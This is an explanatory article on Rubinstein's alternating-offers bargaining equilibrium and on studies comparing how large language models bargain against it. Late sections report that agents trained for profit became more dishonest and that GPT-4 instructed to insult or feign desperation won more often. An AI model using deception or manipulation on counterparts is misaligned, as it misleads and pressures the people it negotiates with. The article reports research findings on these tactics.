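# How large language models bargain compared with Rubinstein's alternating-offers equilibrium

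## Rubinstein's bargaining model and what it predicts

Rubinstein's bargaining model is a mathematical account of how two people divide a sum of money when both lose by waiting. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two players who take turns proposing a division, each free to reject the other's proposal and keep bargaining. The paper showed that fully rational players would immediately agree on one particular division. More recently, researchers have put large language models into the same game, often in self-play, where the same model plays both sides. Rubinstein's model is a useful benchmark because it predicts each player's exact share once the experimenter has fixed how much each player loses by waiting.

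### The rules of the game

In an alternating-offers game, two players, A and B, bargain over how to divide a surplus, which is the total gain that an agreement creates for them. In a sale, the surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. A proposes a division first. If B accepts, the game ends and each player takes the agreed share. If B rejects it, a round passes and B makes a proposal, which A can accept or reject. The players continue to alternate in this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing.

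Each player has a discount factor, δ (delta), which is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay. For a player with δ = 0.9, $100 in the next round is worth $90 now, and $100 two rounds away is worth $81. More patient players have a higher δ. An experimenter can create discounting by shrinking the payoffs each round or by ending the game at random after a rejection. For a player who cares about average earnings, a 10% chance that the game ends with no payoff after each rejection is equivalent to a δ of 0.9.

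The standard version assumes complete information, meaning that both players know each other's payoffs and discount factors. It also assumes that players care only about how much they get and when. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, point out that this omits a good deal of psychology, since earlier offers and rejections don't affect how a player values the final deal. For example, a player in the model who turned down 40% in the first round feels no embarrassment about taking 35% in the third.

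### Why most threats do not count

The most familiar notion of rational play is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It is too weak to predict a particular division here, because any division can result from a Nash equilibrium (Ray, 2006, *Binding Agreements I*). For example, if both players always propose an even split and always refuse less than half, neither can do better by changing strategy. The same argument supports 90–10 and 10–90 splits.

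The weak point is B's threat to refuse. If B has a discount factor of 0.8 and refuses an offer of 45%, B can expect 50% one round later, which is worth only 40% today. Refusing would leave B worse off, and A can work that out. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every point of the game, including points never reached. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) stress in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that a strategy has to cover every situation in which the player might have to move. A's opening offer depends on what B would do after rejecting it, even if B never rejects it.

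### Deriving the split

Let x be the share A keeps when A proposes, and y the share B keeps when B proposes. Because the game has no last round, each player faces the same situation every time they propose, so A can use the same x throughout and B the same y.

Now take B's decision in round one. Accepting gives B 1−x today. Rejecting gives B y in the next round, worth δ_B·y today. A wants to keep as much as possible without provoking a rejection, so A offers just enough to make B indifferent. When B proposes, the same logic applies with the roles reversed. That gives two conditions:

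1−x = δ_B·y

1−y = δ_A·x

Replace y in the first condition with 1−δ_A·x, from the second, and solve for x:

x = (1−δ_B) / (1−δ_A·δ_B)

By symmetry, y = (1−δ_A) / (1−δ_A·δ_B).

In equilibrium, B must accept an offer that leaves B indifferent. Otherwise A would have to offer slightly more, and because A could always make the extra amount smaller, A would have no best offer. A must also not prefer to be rejected. If A asks for too much, B refuses and A gets 1−y a round later, which equals δ_A·x and is less than x even before discounting for the wait.

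This shows that the strategies form an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Ray gives a short proof of uniqueness. Let M_i and m_i be the most and the least that player i can get as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A can always get at least 1−δ_B·M_B, because B will accept any offer worth more than the most it could get by rejecting. B, as proposer, can never get more than 1−δ_A·m_A, because A will not accept less than the least it could get by rejecting. Substituting the second bound into the first gives m_A ≥ (1−δ_B)/(1−δ_A·δ_B). The same steps with the players exchanged show that M_A is at most the same number. The most and the least that A can get are therefore equal, so only one outcome is possible.

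If δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.8, A opens by proposing to keep 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%, and B accepts the remaining 28.6%. If B rejected the offer, B would then propose to keep 35.7%, which is worth 0.8 × 35.7%, or 28.6%, to B now, the same as A's offer. If the discount factors are swapped, so that A is the less patient player, A's share falls by half to 0.1/0.28, or 35.7%.

The players' shares depend heavily on the right to make a counteroffer. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if A alone makes all the offers, A takes the whole sum, even if A is very impatient. The shares also depend on the form of the delay cost. Rubinstein solved another version in which each player pays a fixed fee per round instead of losing a percentage. If A's fee is smaller, A gets everything; if B's is smaller, A gets only an amount equal to B's fee. An experiment that charges $1 a round therefore tests a different prediction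 from one that shrinks the payoffs by 10%.

### What an experiment can test

The equilibrium contains several predictions that an experiment can check separately.

| Prediction | General form | Example, with δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.8 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate agreement | The responder accepts the first offer | The game ends in round one |
| Exact split | The first proposer gets (1−δ_B)/(1−δ_A·δ_B) | 71.4% for A |
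| Patience pays | A player's share rises with that player's own δ | Raising δ_A to 0.95 lifts A to 83.3% |
| First-mover advantage | With equal δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1+δ), more than half | 52.6% if both have δ = 0.9 |
| Acceptance threshold | The responder accepts δ times what he or she would keep as the next proposer, and refuses less | B accepts 28.6% or more; A, when responding, 64.3% or more |
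| No effect of stakes | The shares do not depend on the size of the sum | 71.4% of $100 or of $1 million |

The first-mover advantage shrinks as the players become more patient. When both have δ = 0.5, the opener gets 66.7% and the other player gets 33.3%, but when both have δ = 0.99, the opener gets only 50.3%.

The threshold is harder to observe than the model's other predictions. If both players follow the equilibrium, neither makes an offer below the threshold, so the experimenter sees no rejections. To find a player's threshold, the experimenter has to give that player offers of many different sizes. Play after a rejection is also informative. In equilibrium, A makes the same proposal whenever it is A's turn to propose, so gradual concessions, which most people associate with bargaining, depart from the equilibrium.

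The size of the sum does not affect the predicted split, because it multiplies both sides of every comparison and cancels out. In *GLEE*, a benchmark that includes a language-model version of Rubinstein's game, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) accept this for fully rational players, but they vary the sum because they expect it to matter to people and to language models.

Rubinstein's derivation assumes that A can reduce an offer by any amount, however small, but real money comes in units. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1990), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, proved that with a smallest unit and sufficiently rapid offers, any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If two players with δ = 0.99 divide $100 in whole dollars, a responder who expects $50 next round values it at $49.50 today. Refusing $49 is therefore a credible threat, and the even split can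 be an equilibrium. The same reasoning supports every other split. At δ = 0.9, the $50 is worth only $45 today, so refusing $49 is no longer a credible threat. The same paper shows that, for a fixed discount rate, the equilibrium payoffs converge on Rubinstein's as the unit shrinks. But an experiment with very patient players and coarse units may have no single equilibrium to compare them with.

### A known last round

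No experiment can run forever, and if the players know which round is the last, the prediction changes. They can then solve the game by backward induction, working from the last round back to the first.

The shortest case is the ultimatum game, which has one round. A proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer keeps the whole sum and the responder accepts any offer, since refusing zero gains nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein note that if money comes in whole units, there is a second equilibrium, in which the responder refuses zero and the proposer offers one unit. People do not generally play this way. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this more to the assumed payoffs than to the equilibrium concept, because someone who wants a fair division or resents an insulting one cares about more than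 money.

Now add a round before it. B will propose in round two and take everything, which is worth δ to B in round one, so A must offer δ and keeps 1−δ. With three rounds A is again the last to propose, and B, who can hope for only 1−δ in round two, settles for δ(1−δ) in round one. A keeps 1−δ+δ². Each extra round adds a term with the opposite sign. The University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)*, a set of course notes, carries this through for any odd number of rounds. A chapter on negotiation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* does it for even numbers. Both results fit one formula. With equal discount factors and T rounds, the first proposer gets

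(1−(−δ)^T) / (1+δ)

At δ = 0.9, the opener's share in short games swings from 100% with one round to 10% with two, 91% with three and 18.1% with four. The swings shrink slowly. The opener still gets 69.1% with 11 rounds and about 37.8% with 12, compared with 52.6% when there is no deadline. In these games, whether the opener gets more than half depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, because the player who proposes last has the stronger position. The game needs at least 38 rounds before the deadline changes the opener's share by less than one percentage point. The deadline matters far less when players are impatient. At δ = 0.5, the opener's share in a 12-round game is already almost exactly the 66.7% they would get with no deadline.

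The effect persists when the players are unequally patient. In the earlier example, with δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.8, a known limit of 12 rounds cuts A's share from 71.4% to 61.5%. If delay does not reduce the sum's value, the last proposer takes all of it, however many rounds the game has.

Rubinstein's 1/(1+δ) is the wrong benchmark for a study that tells its players there are 12 rounds, because it assumes bargaining can continue indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues run both finite and "infinite" games, and the "infinite" ones have a large number of rounds that the players do not know. That is a reasonable approximation, provided the players do not guess at a limit and plan around it.

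### When the players have secrets

These predictions assume complete information. In much real bargaining, at least one player has private information, meaning they know something about payoffs that the other does not. For example, a seller rarely knows the highest price the buyer would pay.

Suppose a seller has no use for an item, and the buyer is equally likely to value it at $100 or $40. The seller can name one price. Asking $40 brings in $40 for certain. Asking $99 brings in $99 half the time, or $49.50 on average, so a rational seller asks $99. Half the time, this means there is no sale, even though both sides would have gained from one at a lower price. If the seller can try again later at a lower price, a buyer who values the item at $100 has a reason to refuse the first offer and act like one who values it at $40.

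When players have private information, an offer or a refusal can reveal some of it, so the solution must specify what each player concludes from the other's moves. Researchers usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with private information by having players update their beliefs from what they observe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, identifies the timing of agreement as a key new issue in such games. Haggling for six rounds is a mistake under complete information but may be correct play under private information, so a researcher cannot call it an error without first solving the game with private information included.

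### Matching one prediction and missing another

Two players can reach or come close to the equilibrium split without any strategic reasoning. Suppose both ignore discount factors, always propose an even split and accept any offer of half or more. They agree in round one, whatever the stakes. When both have δ = 0.9 and there is no deadline, their 50% is within three percentage points of the equilibrium. When δ_A = 0.8 and δ_B = 0.833, the equilibrium is an even split, so they match it exactly. But when δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.8, the opener gets 21 percentage points less than predicted, because neither player responds to patience.

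Conversely, a player might respond to patience in the right direction but by half the right amount, or accept offers at the correct threshold but propose far too generously. The sum of the two players' discounted payoffs does not reveal this generosity, because it is the same for any division agreed in round one. The most informative experiments therefore use unequal discount factors, so that the equilibrium split is far from half and changes when the experimenter swaps the roles.

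## Experiments that measure the gap from a computed equilibrium

To measure how far language models are from Rubinstein's equilibrium, researchers have to set the discount factors, calculate the equilibrium split and compare it with the deals the models make. One 2024 study did not set discount factors, which limits what its results can show. The 2024 experiments also used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to how current systems bargain.

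### Inferring patience from prices

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item, with the seller always making the first offer. In the experiments that bear on Rubinstein's model, both agents knew the seller's cost, fixed at $1,000, and the buyer's value, which the researchers raised from $1,000 to $2,900. In equilibrium, the seller's share of the surplus stays the same as the surplus grows. The observed share was roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000. Below that it was less stable, and the researchers left those cases out of their averages.

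They described each split by its price bias, which is the seller's share minus one half. A bias of 0 is an even split, and a bias of 0.5 means that the seller takes everything. If both players have the same discount factor, the opener's equilibrium share is 1/(1+δ), so

bias = 1/(1+δ) − 1/2

Deng and colleagues used this formula in reverse to infer δ from the price. When they told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly, the average bias was 0.28, so the seller got 78% of the surplus. Solving 1/(1+δ) = 0.78 gives a δ of about 0.28, which matches the bias only by coincidence. When they told both agents to be patient, the bias was 0.13, which gives a δ of about 0.59.

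The direction is right, since the first-mover advantage should be larger when players are less patient, but this is a weak test of the theory. The researchers never gave the agents a discount factor, so there was no predicted split to compare with the actual one. Any seller's share between 50% and 100% corresponds to some δ between 0 and 1, and the formula could fit even a share below half if the two agents had different discount factors. A seller that always held out for 78%, for reasons unrelated to delay, would produce the same constant share and the same inferred δ.

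The two sets of prompts differed in more than patience. The researchers told the "patient" seller to keep negotiating after an acceptable offer and to treat the buyer's maximum as a target. They told the "impatient" seller that a slightly lower price was fine if it closed the deal. Any of these instructions could have moved the price. Information could have moved it too, since the bias fell from 0.28 to about 0 when the "impatient" buyer knew the seller's cost but the seller did not know the buyer's value. Deng and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say they did not expect an exact match.

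### Calculating the equilibrium from stated discount factors

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *STRIDE*, did tell both agents the discount factors. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a game with a known last round, so that backward induction gives a single equilibrium. The item was worth 1 to the buyer and cost the seller 0, so the price equaled the seller's share. For each deadline of three, six or nine rounds, they drew ten random pairs of discount factors between 0.5 and 1. They instructed each agent to assume a rational opponent.

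The buyer made the first offer. Backward induction works as it does with equal discount factors, and in a three-round game it gives an opening price of δ_S(1−δ_B). If δ_B = 0.7 and δ_S = 0.8, the buyer should offer 0.24.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o on its own with GPT-4o given three kinds of help. The scores are how often the agents reached the equilibrium when the same kind of agent played both sides.

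| Help given to GPT-4o | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond an instruction to reason step by step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Code interpreter | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Code interpreter and an example program | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| STRIDE's calculation tools | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

The code interpreter, which let GPT-4o write and run programs, did not help. GPT-4o tried to program the backward induction but made mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few examples of this calculation for bargaining games. The program is only a few lines long, and a current model would very likely get it right.

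STRIDE's tools perform most of the strategic calculation. One takes the payoff the opponent would get by refusing and returns the equilibrium price for the current round. GPT-4o saw a worked example and had to call the tools in the right order. Its higher scores show that it could follow a procedure for backward induction, which is much easier than devising one. In a harder version, where the seller made every offer without knowing the buyer's value, GPT-4o scored 0.44 to 0.49 on its own and 0.69 to 0.79 with tools.

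With only ten games per deadline, small differences between these scores mean little. The scores seem to average over individual decisions, because ten games each counted as a success or a failure could not produce a score of 0.79. Li and colleagues say the unaided agents failed when they had to make an offer, because they could not name a price close to the equilibrium.

In matches against an agent with tools, unaided buyers also paid more than the equilibrium price. They paid 0.43 in three-round games, where the equilibrium price averaged 0.22. They paid 0.70 in both six-round and nine-round games, where the equilibrium prices were 0.65 and 0.49. A preference for even splits can't be the whole explanation, because an even split in the nine-round games would have been very close to the equilibrium price. Buyers may have opened too generously, or they may have opened so low that the seller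 refused and named a higher price in the next round.

Unaided sellers did much better. When a buyer with tools made the first offer, the average sale price was within 0.01 of the equilibrium for every deadline. In the three-round games, the seller settled for 13% of the surplus, which is correct play, although a seller that accepted almost any offer would have produced the same result.

Newer models may also apply backward induction only part of the way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Backward induction predicts defection in every round, because players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and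 so on back to the first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so it followed backward induction in the last round but not consistently in the earlier ones. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since cooperating early leaves a player better off if the opponent cooperates in return.

### How long agreement takes

Liang and Xu (2026) ran a much larger test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a wholesale contract that set both a quantity and a total payment. The seller's cost was $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell at $60. Customers would want either about 80 units or about 40. The buyer knew which, but the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Payoffs shrank with each round, and both agents knew both discount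 factors. The game ended after ten rounds if they had not agreed.

Because the buyer has private information, the benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Liang and Xu built it from a 2015 supply-chain model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu. Some delay is rational in this game. If the buyer opens, the quantity it proposes reveals the demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, but a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer in round two. On average, agreement should take 1.25 rounds.

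In the main experiment, each model played itself 240 times. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took an average of 2.98 rounds. Their contracts achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus before discounting but only 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Delay alone lost between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible surplus across the discount factors tested. The discounted figures depend heavily on the researchers' choice of discount factors, some of which were very low. For a player with δ = 0.4, a single extra round reduces the payoff by 60%. The number of rounds is therefore easier to compare with other studies.

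More capable models wrote better contracts but took longer to agree on them. The three flagship models averaged 3.25 rounds and the three weakest averaged 2.75. After discounting, the flagship models achieved 65.3% of the greatest possible surplus and the weakest achieved 65.4%. More reasoning did help OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When Liang and Xu raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its average fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the discounted surplus rose from 70.7% to 78.5%.

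Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. Sellers proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the ideal quantities of 80 for high-demand buyers and 40 for low-demand buyers, which suited neither type. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand. When buyers opened, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units and low-demand buyers for 41.6, both close to the ideal. But the agents still haggled over the price, and games in which the buyer opened were no shorter.

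### How much patience changes the split

Liang and Xu used four pairs of discount factors, three of them unequal, so they could test whether the more patient player gets a larger share of the surplus, and how much larger. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus when each model played itself.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Equilibrium | Models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
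| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% | +26.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% | +27.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% | −20.5 |

The models responded to patience in the direction the equilibrium predicts, but much less than it predicts. Between the two most unequal conditions, the buyer's share rose by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78. Cutting the buyer's δ from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but it had almost no effect. The near-perfect match in the first row is weak evidence of strategic reasoning, since a habit of even splits would produce it too.

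With complete information, the ten-round limit changes the predicted shares by less than one percentage point when one player's δ is 0.4 and the other's is 0.9, so it does not explain the gap.

Liang and Xu call stated patience the strongest single driver of the split, responsible for 90% of the explained variation. But the four factors they compared (patience, the buyer's demand, who opened, and how capable the model was) together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The comparison also left out which company had made the model, which mattered a great deal.

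Because the models barely reacted to moderate impatience, a firm could gain by understating its patience to its buying agent. Suppose the firm's true δ is 0.9, the same as the seller's. In equilibrium, the firm would lose heavily by telling the agent that δ was 0.7. But in the experiment, five of the nine models earned more as buyers, on average, when Liang and Xu gave them a lower δ than the true one. Depending on the model, they reached agreement more often, settled sooner or got better terms. No model earned more on average as a seller when its δ was understated.

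The first-mover advantage was also small, even though the researchers had told the agents that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder." Buyers got 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they did not, a gap of 1.3 points versus about 4 in the benchmark. This comparison is less reliable than the one for patience because the ten-round limit matters here. With complete information and a δ of 0.9 on both sides, the limit cuts the opener's predicted share from 52.6% to 34.3%.

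Averages can also hide serious mistakes. The weakest models' average buyer share was within one percentage point of the equilibrium, while the flagships' was 16 points too high. The weakest models' shares varied so widely that errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In 19.2% of their agreements, these models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, which the flagships never did.

In a separate set of 540 negotiations, Liang and Xu removed discounting from both the prompts and the payoffs. Compared with games in which both players had a δ of 0.9, the average length rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the share of deals made in round one fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. The quality of the contracts and the average split hardly changed. Discounting therefore made the agents settle somewhat sooner, but not nearly soon enough. Liang and Xu note that theory gives no unique split without discounting.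 That is true of a game with no last round, but these agents knew about the ten-round limit, and with complete information that limit would favor whoever made the tenth offer.

### Differences between providers

The equilibrium depends on the players' payoffs, information and patience, so it is the same whichever company's model is playing, but the actual splits differed by company. When models played themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. That range is about as wide as the entire effect of patience in the table above. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, gave the buyer 91%. The order of the three companies stayed the same when Liang and Xu removed discounting, and most models' splits changed little when the agents could exchange only numbers.

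In self-play, a high buyer's share can mean a tough buyer or a soft seller, so Liang and Xu also paired the three flagships with one another. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, so much of its 91% buyer's share in self-play came from weak selling. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. As a buyer, it was also furthest from equilibrium, at 21.5 points above the benchmark, compared with 9.5 for GPT-5.2. A player can do better than equilibrium by demanding more from a softer opponent, because equilibrium play is the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium.

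Affonso found less variation in how much models demanded. In matches between different models, average demands in bargaining ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, and the more cooperative models did not demand less. These figures don't measure how far the demands were from an alternating-offers equilibrium, but they suggest that a model's behavior in cooperation games doesn't reliably predict how hard it will bargain.

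### Training agents to earn more

Training a model to earn more from bargaining does not necessarily bring it closer to equilibrium. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rewarded agents for their profits in a game where both sides name a price at the same time. Their benchmark was an even split, which is the Nash bargaining solution for this game, not Rubinstein's equilibrium. Training made the agents better at getting good deals but also more dishonest. When both sides trained together, the outcomes favored the seller, and the total gains were lower than before training.

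In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to bargain through alternating offers. The models first imitated example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then learned by trial and error against a stronger model. This brought back the lost deals but gave up some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss.

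## What GLEE, NegotiationArena and the Hua et al. workflow measure

Three works from 2024 test how language models bargain: the GLEE benchmark, the NegotiationArena benchmark, and Hua et al.'s study of prompts that walk a model through a game-theory calculation. Only GLEE includes Rubinstein's game, and none of the three reports as a main result how far the models' deals were from his equilibrium. But the rules of their games are often precise enough to work out a prediction, and some of their results can be compared with it.

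### GLEE's scores

In GLEE's bargaining games, Shapira and colleagues had models divide $100, $10,000 or $1 million by alternating offers. The instructions described discounting as inflation that reduced the money's value to a player by, for example, 10% each round. Each player's δ was 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1. The games had either a known limit of 12 rounds or a much higher limit that the players did not know. The researchers also varied whether the players knew each other's δ and whether they could attach messages to their offers. Across the resulting 384 configurations, 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played about 33,700 games.

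The main results cover three measures: self-gain, which is what a player earns, efficiency and fairness. If the players agree in round t and A's share is p, then

efficiency = δ_A^(t−1)·p + δ_B^(t−1)·(1−p)

fairness = 1 − 4(p − 1/2)²

If they never agree, efficiency is 0 and fairness is 1, because both players get nothing.

Efficiency is relevant to the prediction of immediate agreement because any deal in round one scores 1 and delay usually lowers the score. But one round of delay lowers the score by 20% when both players have δ = 0.8, by 5% when both have δ = 0.95, and not at all when both have δ = 1, so the average delay can't be worked out from average efficiency alone. The number of messages gives a rough estimate. Half the configurations allowed messages, and in those the models sent one with each offer, about 45,800 in total. That suggests about 2.7 offers per game, close to the 2.98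 rounds that Liang and Xu found.

Fairness measures how close a split is to even, and the equilibrium split is usually uneven. When δ_A = 0.9, δ_B = 0.8 and there is no known deadline, the equilibrium share of 71.4% scores 0.82, while an even split scores 1.

Many configurations have extreme equilibrium predictions. Of the 16 pairs of discount factors, nine have both players below 1, and A's equilibrium share in these ranges from 20.8% to 83.3%. In six pairs, only one player loses by waiting, so the equilibrium gives the other everything and the fairness score is 0. When both have δ = 1, there is no unique prediction. Across the other 15 pairs, equilibrium play would have an average fairness score of about 0.51.

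Those figures apply to games with no known deadline. With a limit of 12 rounds, B makes the last offer, which can change the prediction a lot. For example, if δ_A = 1 and δ_B = 0.9, A's equilibrium share falls from 100% to 46.9%.

Shapira and colleagues print a sample game in which these scores are high although play is far from equilibrium. Alice and Bob had ten rounds to divide $1,000. Bob's share lost 10% of its value each round, while Alice's kept its full value. By backward induction, Alice should have opened by asking for about $410, but she asked for $900, and Bob correctly refused. Bob should then have asked for about $656, but he asked for $500, and Alice accepted. The game scores 0.95 for efficiency and 1 for fairness, even though both proposals missed the equilibrium by more than $150.

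### What changed the outcomes in GLEE

Shapira and colleagues used linear regression to separate the effects of the rules from those of the models. The table shows how many percentage points efficiency and fairness changed when the players knew each other's discount factors.

| Known 12-round limit? | Messages allowed? | Change in efficiency | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −2.2 | −2.8 |
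| No | Yes | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| Yes | No | −2.9 | −3.8 |
| Yes | Yes | −1.6 | −3.5 |

In Shapira and colleagues' figures, efficiency and fairness both fell under complete information in all four cases, and efficiency fell more when the players could not send messages. This contradicts their statement that complete information seems to reduce the two measures only when players can send messages.

Theory would suggest a rise in efficiency rather than a drop, since private information is the usual reason rational players delay. The drop in fairness is easier to reconcile with Rubinstein's model, because players who know which of them is more patient should divide the money less evenly. But the fairness score is the same whichever player gets the larger share, so it can't show whether the more patient player gained.

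The known 12-round limit lowered efficiency by 3.0 to 3.7 points. With complete information, rational players would agree in round one with or without the limit, so the drop is another departure from equilibrium. Messages raised efficiency by 0.6 to 1.9 points and fairness by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

Differences between models were mostly small. When proposing first, 12 of the 13 models scored within 2.8 points of one another on self-gain, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored well below the rest. The best model depended on the opponent. Mistral Large was one of the weaker first proposers overall but earned more than any other model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

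Shapira and colleagues also treated the choice of model as a game between two users. In its only equilibrium without randomization, one user picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet to go first and the other picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet to go second. Neither user would gain by switching models, but the models' offers may still differ from those Rubinstein predicts.

### Playing the equilibrium against real opponents

A 2026 competition based on GLEE tested how players fare when they follow the theory. Entrants' agents played against a shared pool of people, language-model agents and simpler programs. Each agent's score depended on how its earnings ranked among those of other players in the same role and configuration.

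In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) describe an entry that used fixed rules instead of a language model. It calculated the equilibrium share, then adjusted its demands to what other players usually earned. When they replayed recorded games with a version that relied on the equilibrium alone, its average rating fell by about 2,000 points, or 25 percentile points. Much of that loss depends on their estimates of how opponents would have responded to different offers. In replays that needed no such estimates, the loss was 418 to 678 points, or about 5 to 8 percentile points. A version that insisted on even splits lost about as much.

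*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that estimated its opponent's discount factor and applied Rubinstein's solution. Across the competition's three types of game, several theoretically optimal strategies lost heavily to opponents who broke the theory's assumptions.

Srivastava and Aqlan also estimated the smallest share their opponents would accept. The next table gives their median estimates for opponents identified as AI agents, in games with a known deadline where their own agent had δ = 0.95. The equilibrium column gives the corresponding share for the first offer the opponent receives, calculated by backward induction with GLEE's 12-round limit.

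| Who makes the last offer | Opponent's δ | Equilibrium threshold | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Aqlan's agent | 0.8 | 12% | 28% |
| Srivastava and Aqlan's agent | 1 | 23% | 51–52% |
| The opponent | 0.8 | 33% | 31–32% |
| The opponent | 1 | 100% | 55–56% |

The opponents held out for more when they were more patient, but they barely responded to who would make the last offer. Making the last offer should have raised their threshold by 21 points at δ = 0.8 and by 77 points at δ = 1, but the estimated threshold rose by only 3 to 5 points. Some of these agents may have followed fixed rules, so the figures describe the competition's AI agents as a group, not language models alone.

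### A deadline without discounting

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three games, in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024). They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, running 60 negotiations for each pair of models in each order.

Two of the games have little to do with Rubinstein's predictions. In the resource exchange game, one player starts with 25 Xs and 5 Ys and the other with the reverse, and each is told to maximize its total resources. Any gain in one player's total is a loss in the other's, so there is no surplus to divide. GPT-4 still made offers such as ten Xs for three Ys, to "diversify". In the sale game, the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, but neither knows the other's figure. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying an average of 41. The researchers could not have calculated an equilibrium price without stating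 what each player believes about the other's figure.

The multi-turn ultimatum game is closer to Rubinstein's. Player 1 starts with $100, and the players have eight turns to agree on a split or both get nothing. The money keeps its full value throughout, so both players have δ = 1. Bianchi and colleagues explain that in a three-turn version, the player who moves last can only accept or refuse. Under the same rule, Player 2 can only accept or refuse on turn eight, so Player 1 makes the last offer on turn seven. In one game, GPT-4 reasoned as Player 2 that it would have no power to negotiate on its fourth move, which is turn eight.

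With no discounting, the player who makes the last offer takes everything or nearly everything, so the equilibrium gives Player 1 $99 or $100. The theory does not predict when the players will agree, because delay does not reduce their payoffs. The game therefore tests whether models account for the advantage of making the last offer, but not how patience affects their bargaining.

The models' results were far from this prediction. Claude 2.1 was the most consistent Player 1, averaging more than $60 against every opponent. When GPT-4 played itself, Player 2 averaged about $49 instead of the predicted $1 or nothing. These averages count failed negotiations as $0, so they slightly understate what the players got when they agreed.

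In a smaller experiment, Bianchi and colleagues tested which offers GPT-4 would accept when its only remaining choice was to accept or get nothing. They gave it every possible offer from 0 to 10 units, 20 times each. In the standard ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount, as theory predicts. In the three-turn version, it faced the same final choice but was less likely to accept less fair offers. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning, so it may have memorized the textbook answer without being able to apply it to an unfamiliar version.

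Player 1's share also rose with the amount at stake, although it should not have, and reached almost 79% when the players divided $10 billion. This moved the split closer to equilibrium, but probably for the wrong reason. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that Player 2 was willing to accept a very large sum even if the split was unfair.

### Insults, begging and first offers

In Rubinstein's model, words have no effect unless they change a player's payoffs or information. Bianchi and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4, as Player 2, to insult and humiliate its opponent or to fake desperation and beg. Player 1 was an ordinary GPT-4, and each pair played 80 games.

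In the ultimatum game, an ordinary Player 2 almost never got more than half. An insulting Player 2 got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was still about $49 because more negotiations collapsed, leaving both sides with nothing. Begging also made Player 2 win more often. Bianchi and colleagues report that feigned desperation could raise payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4.

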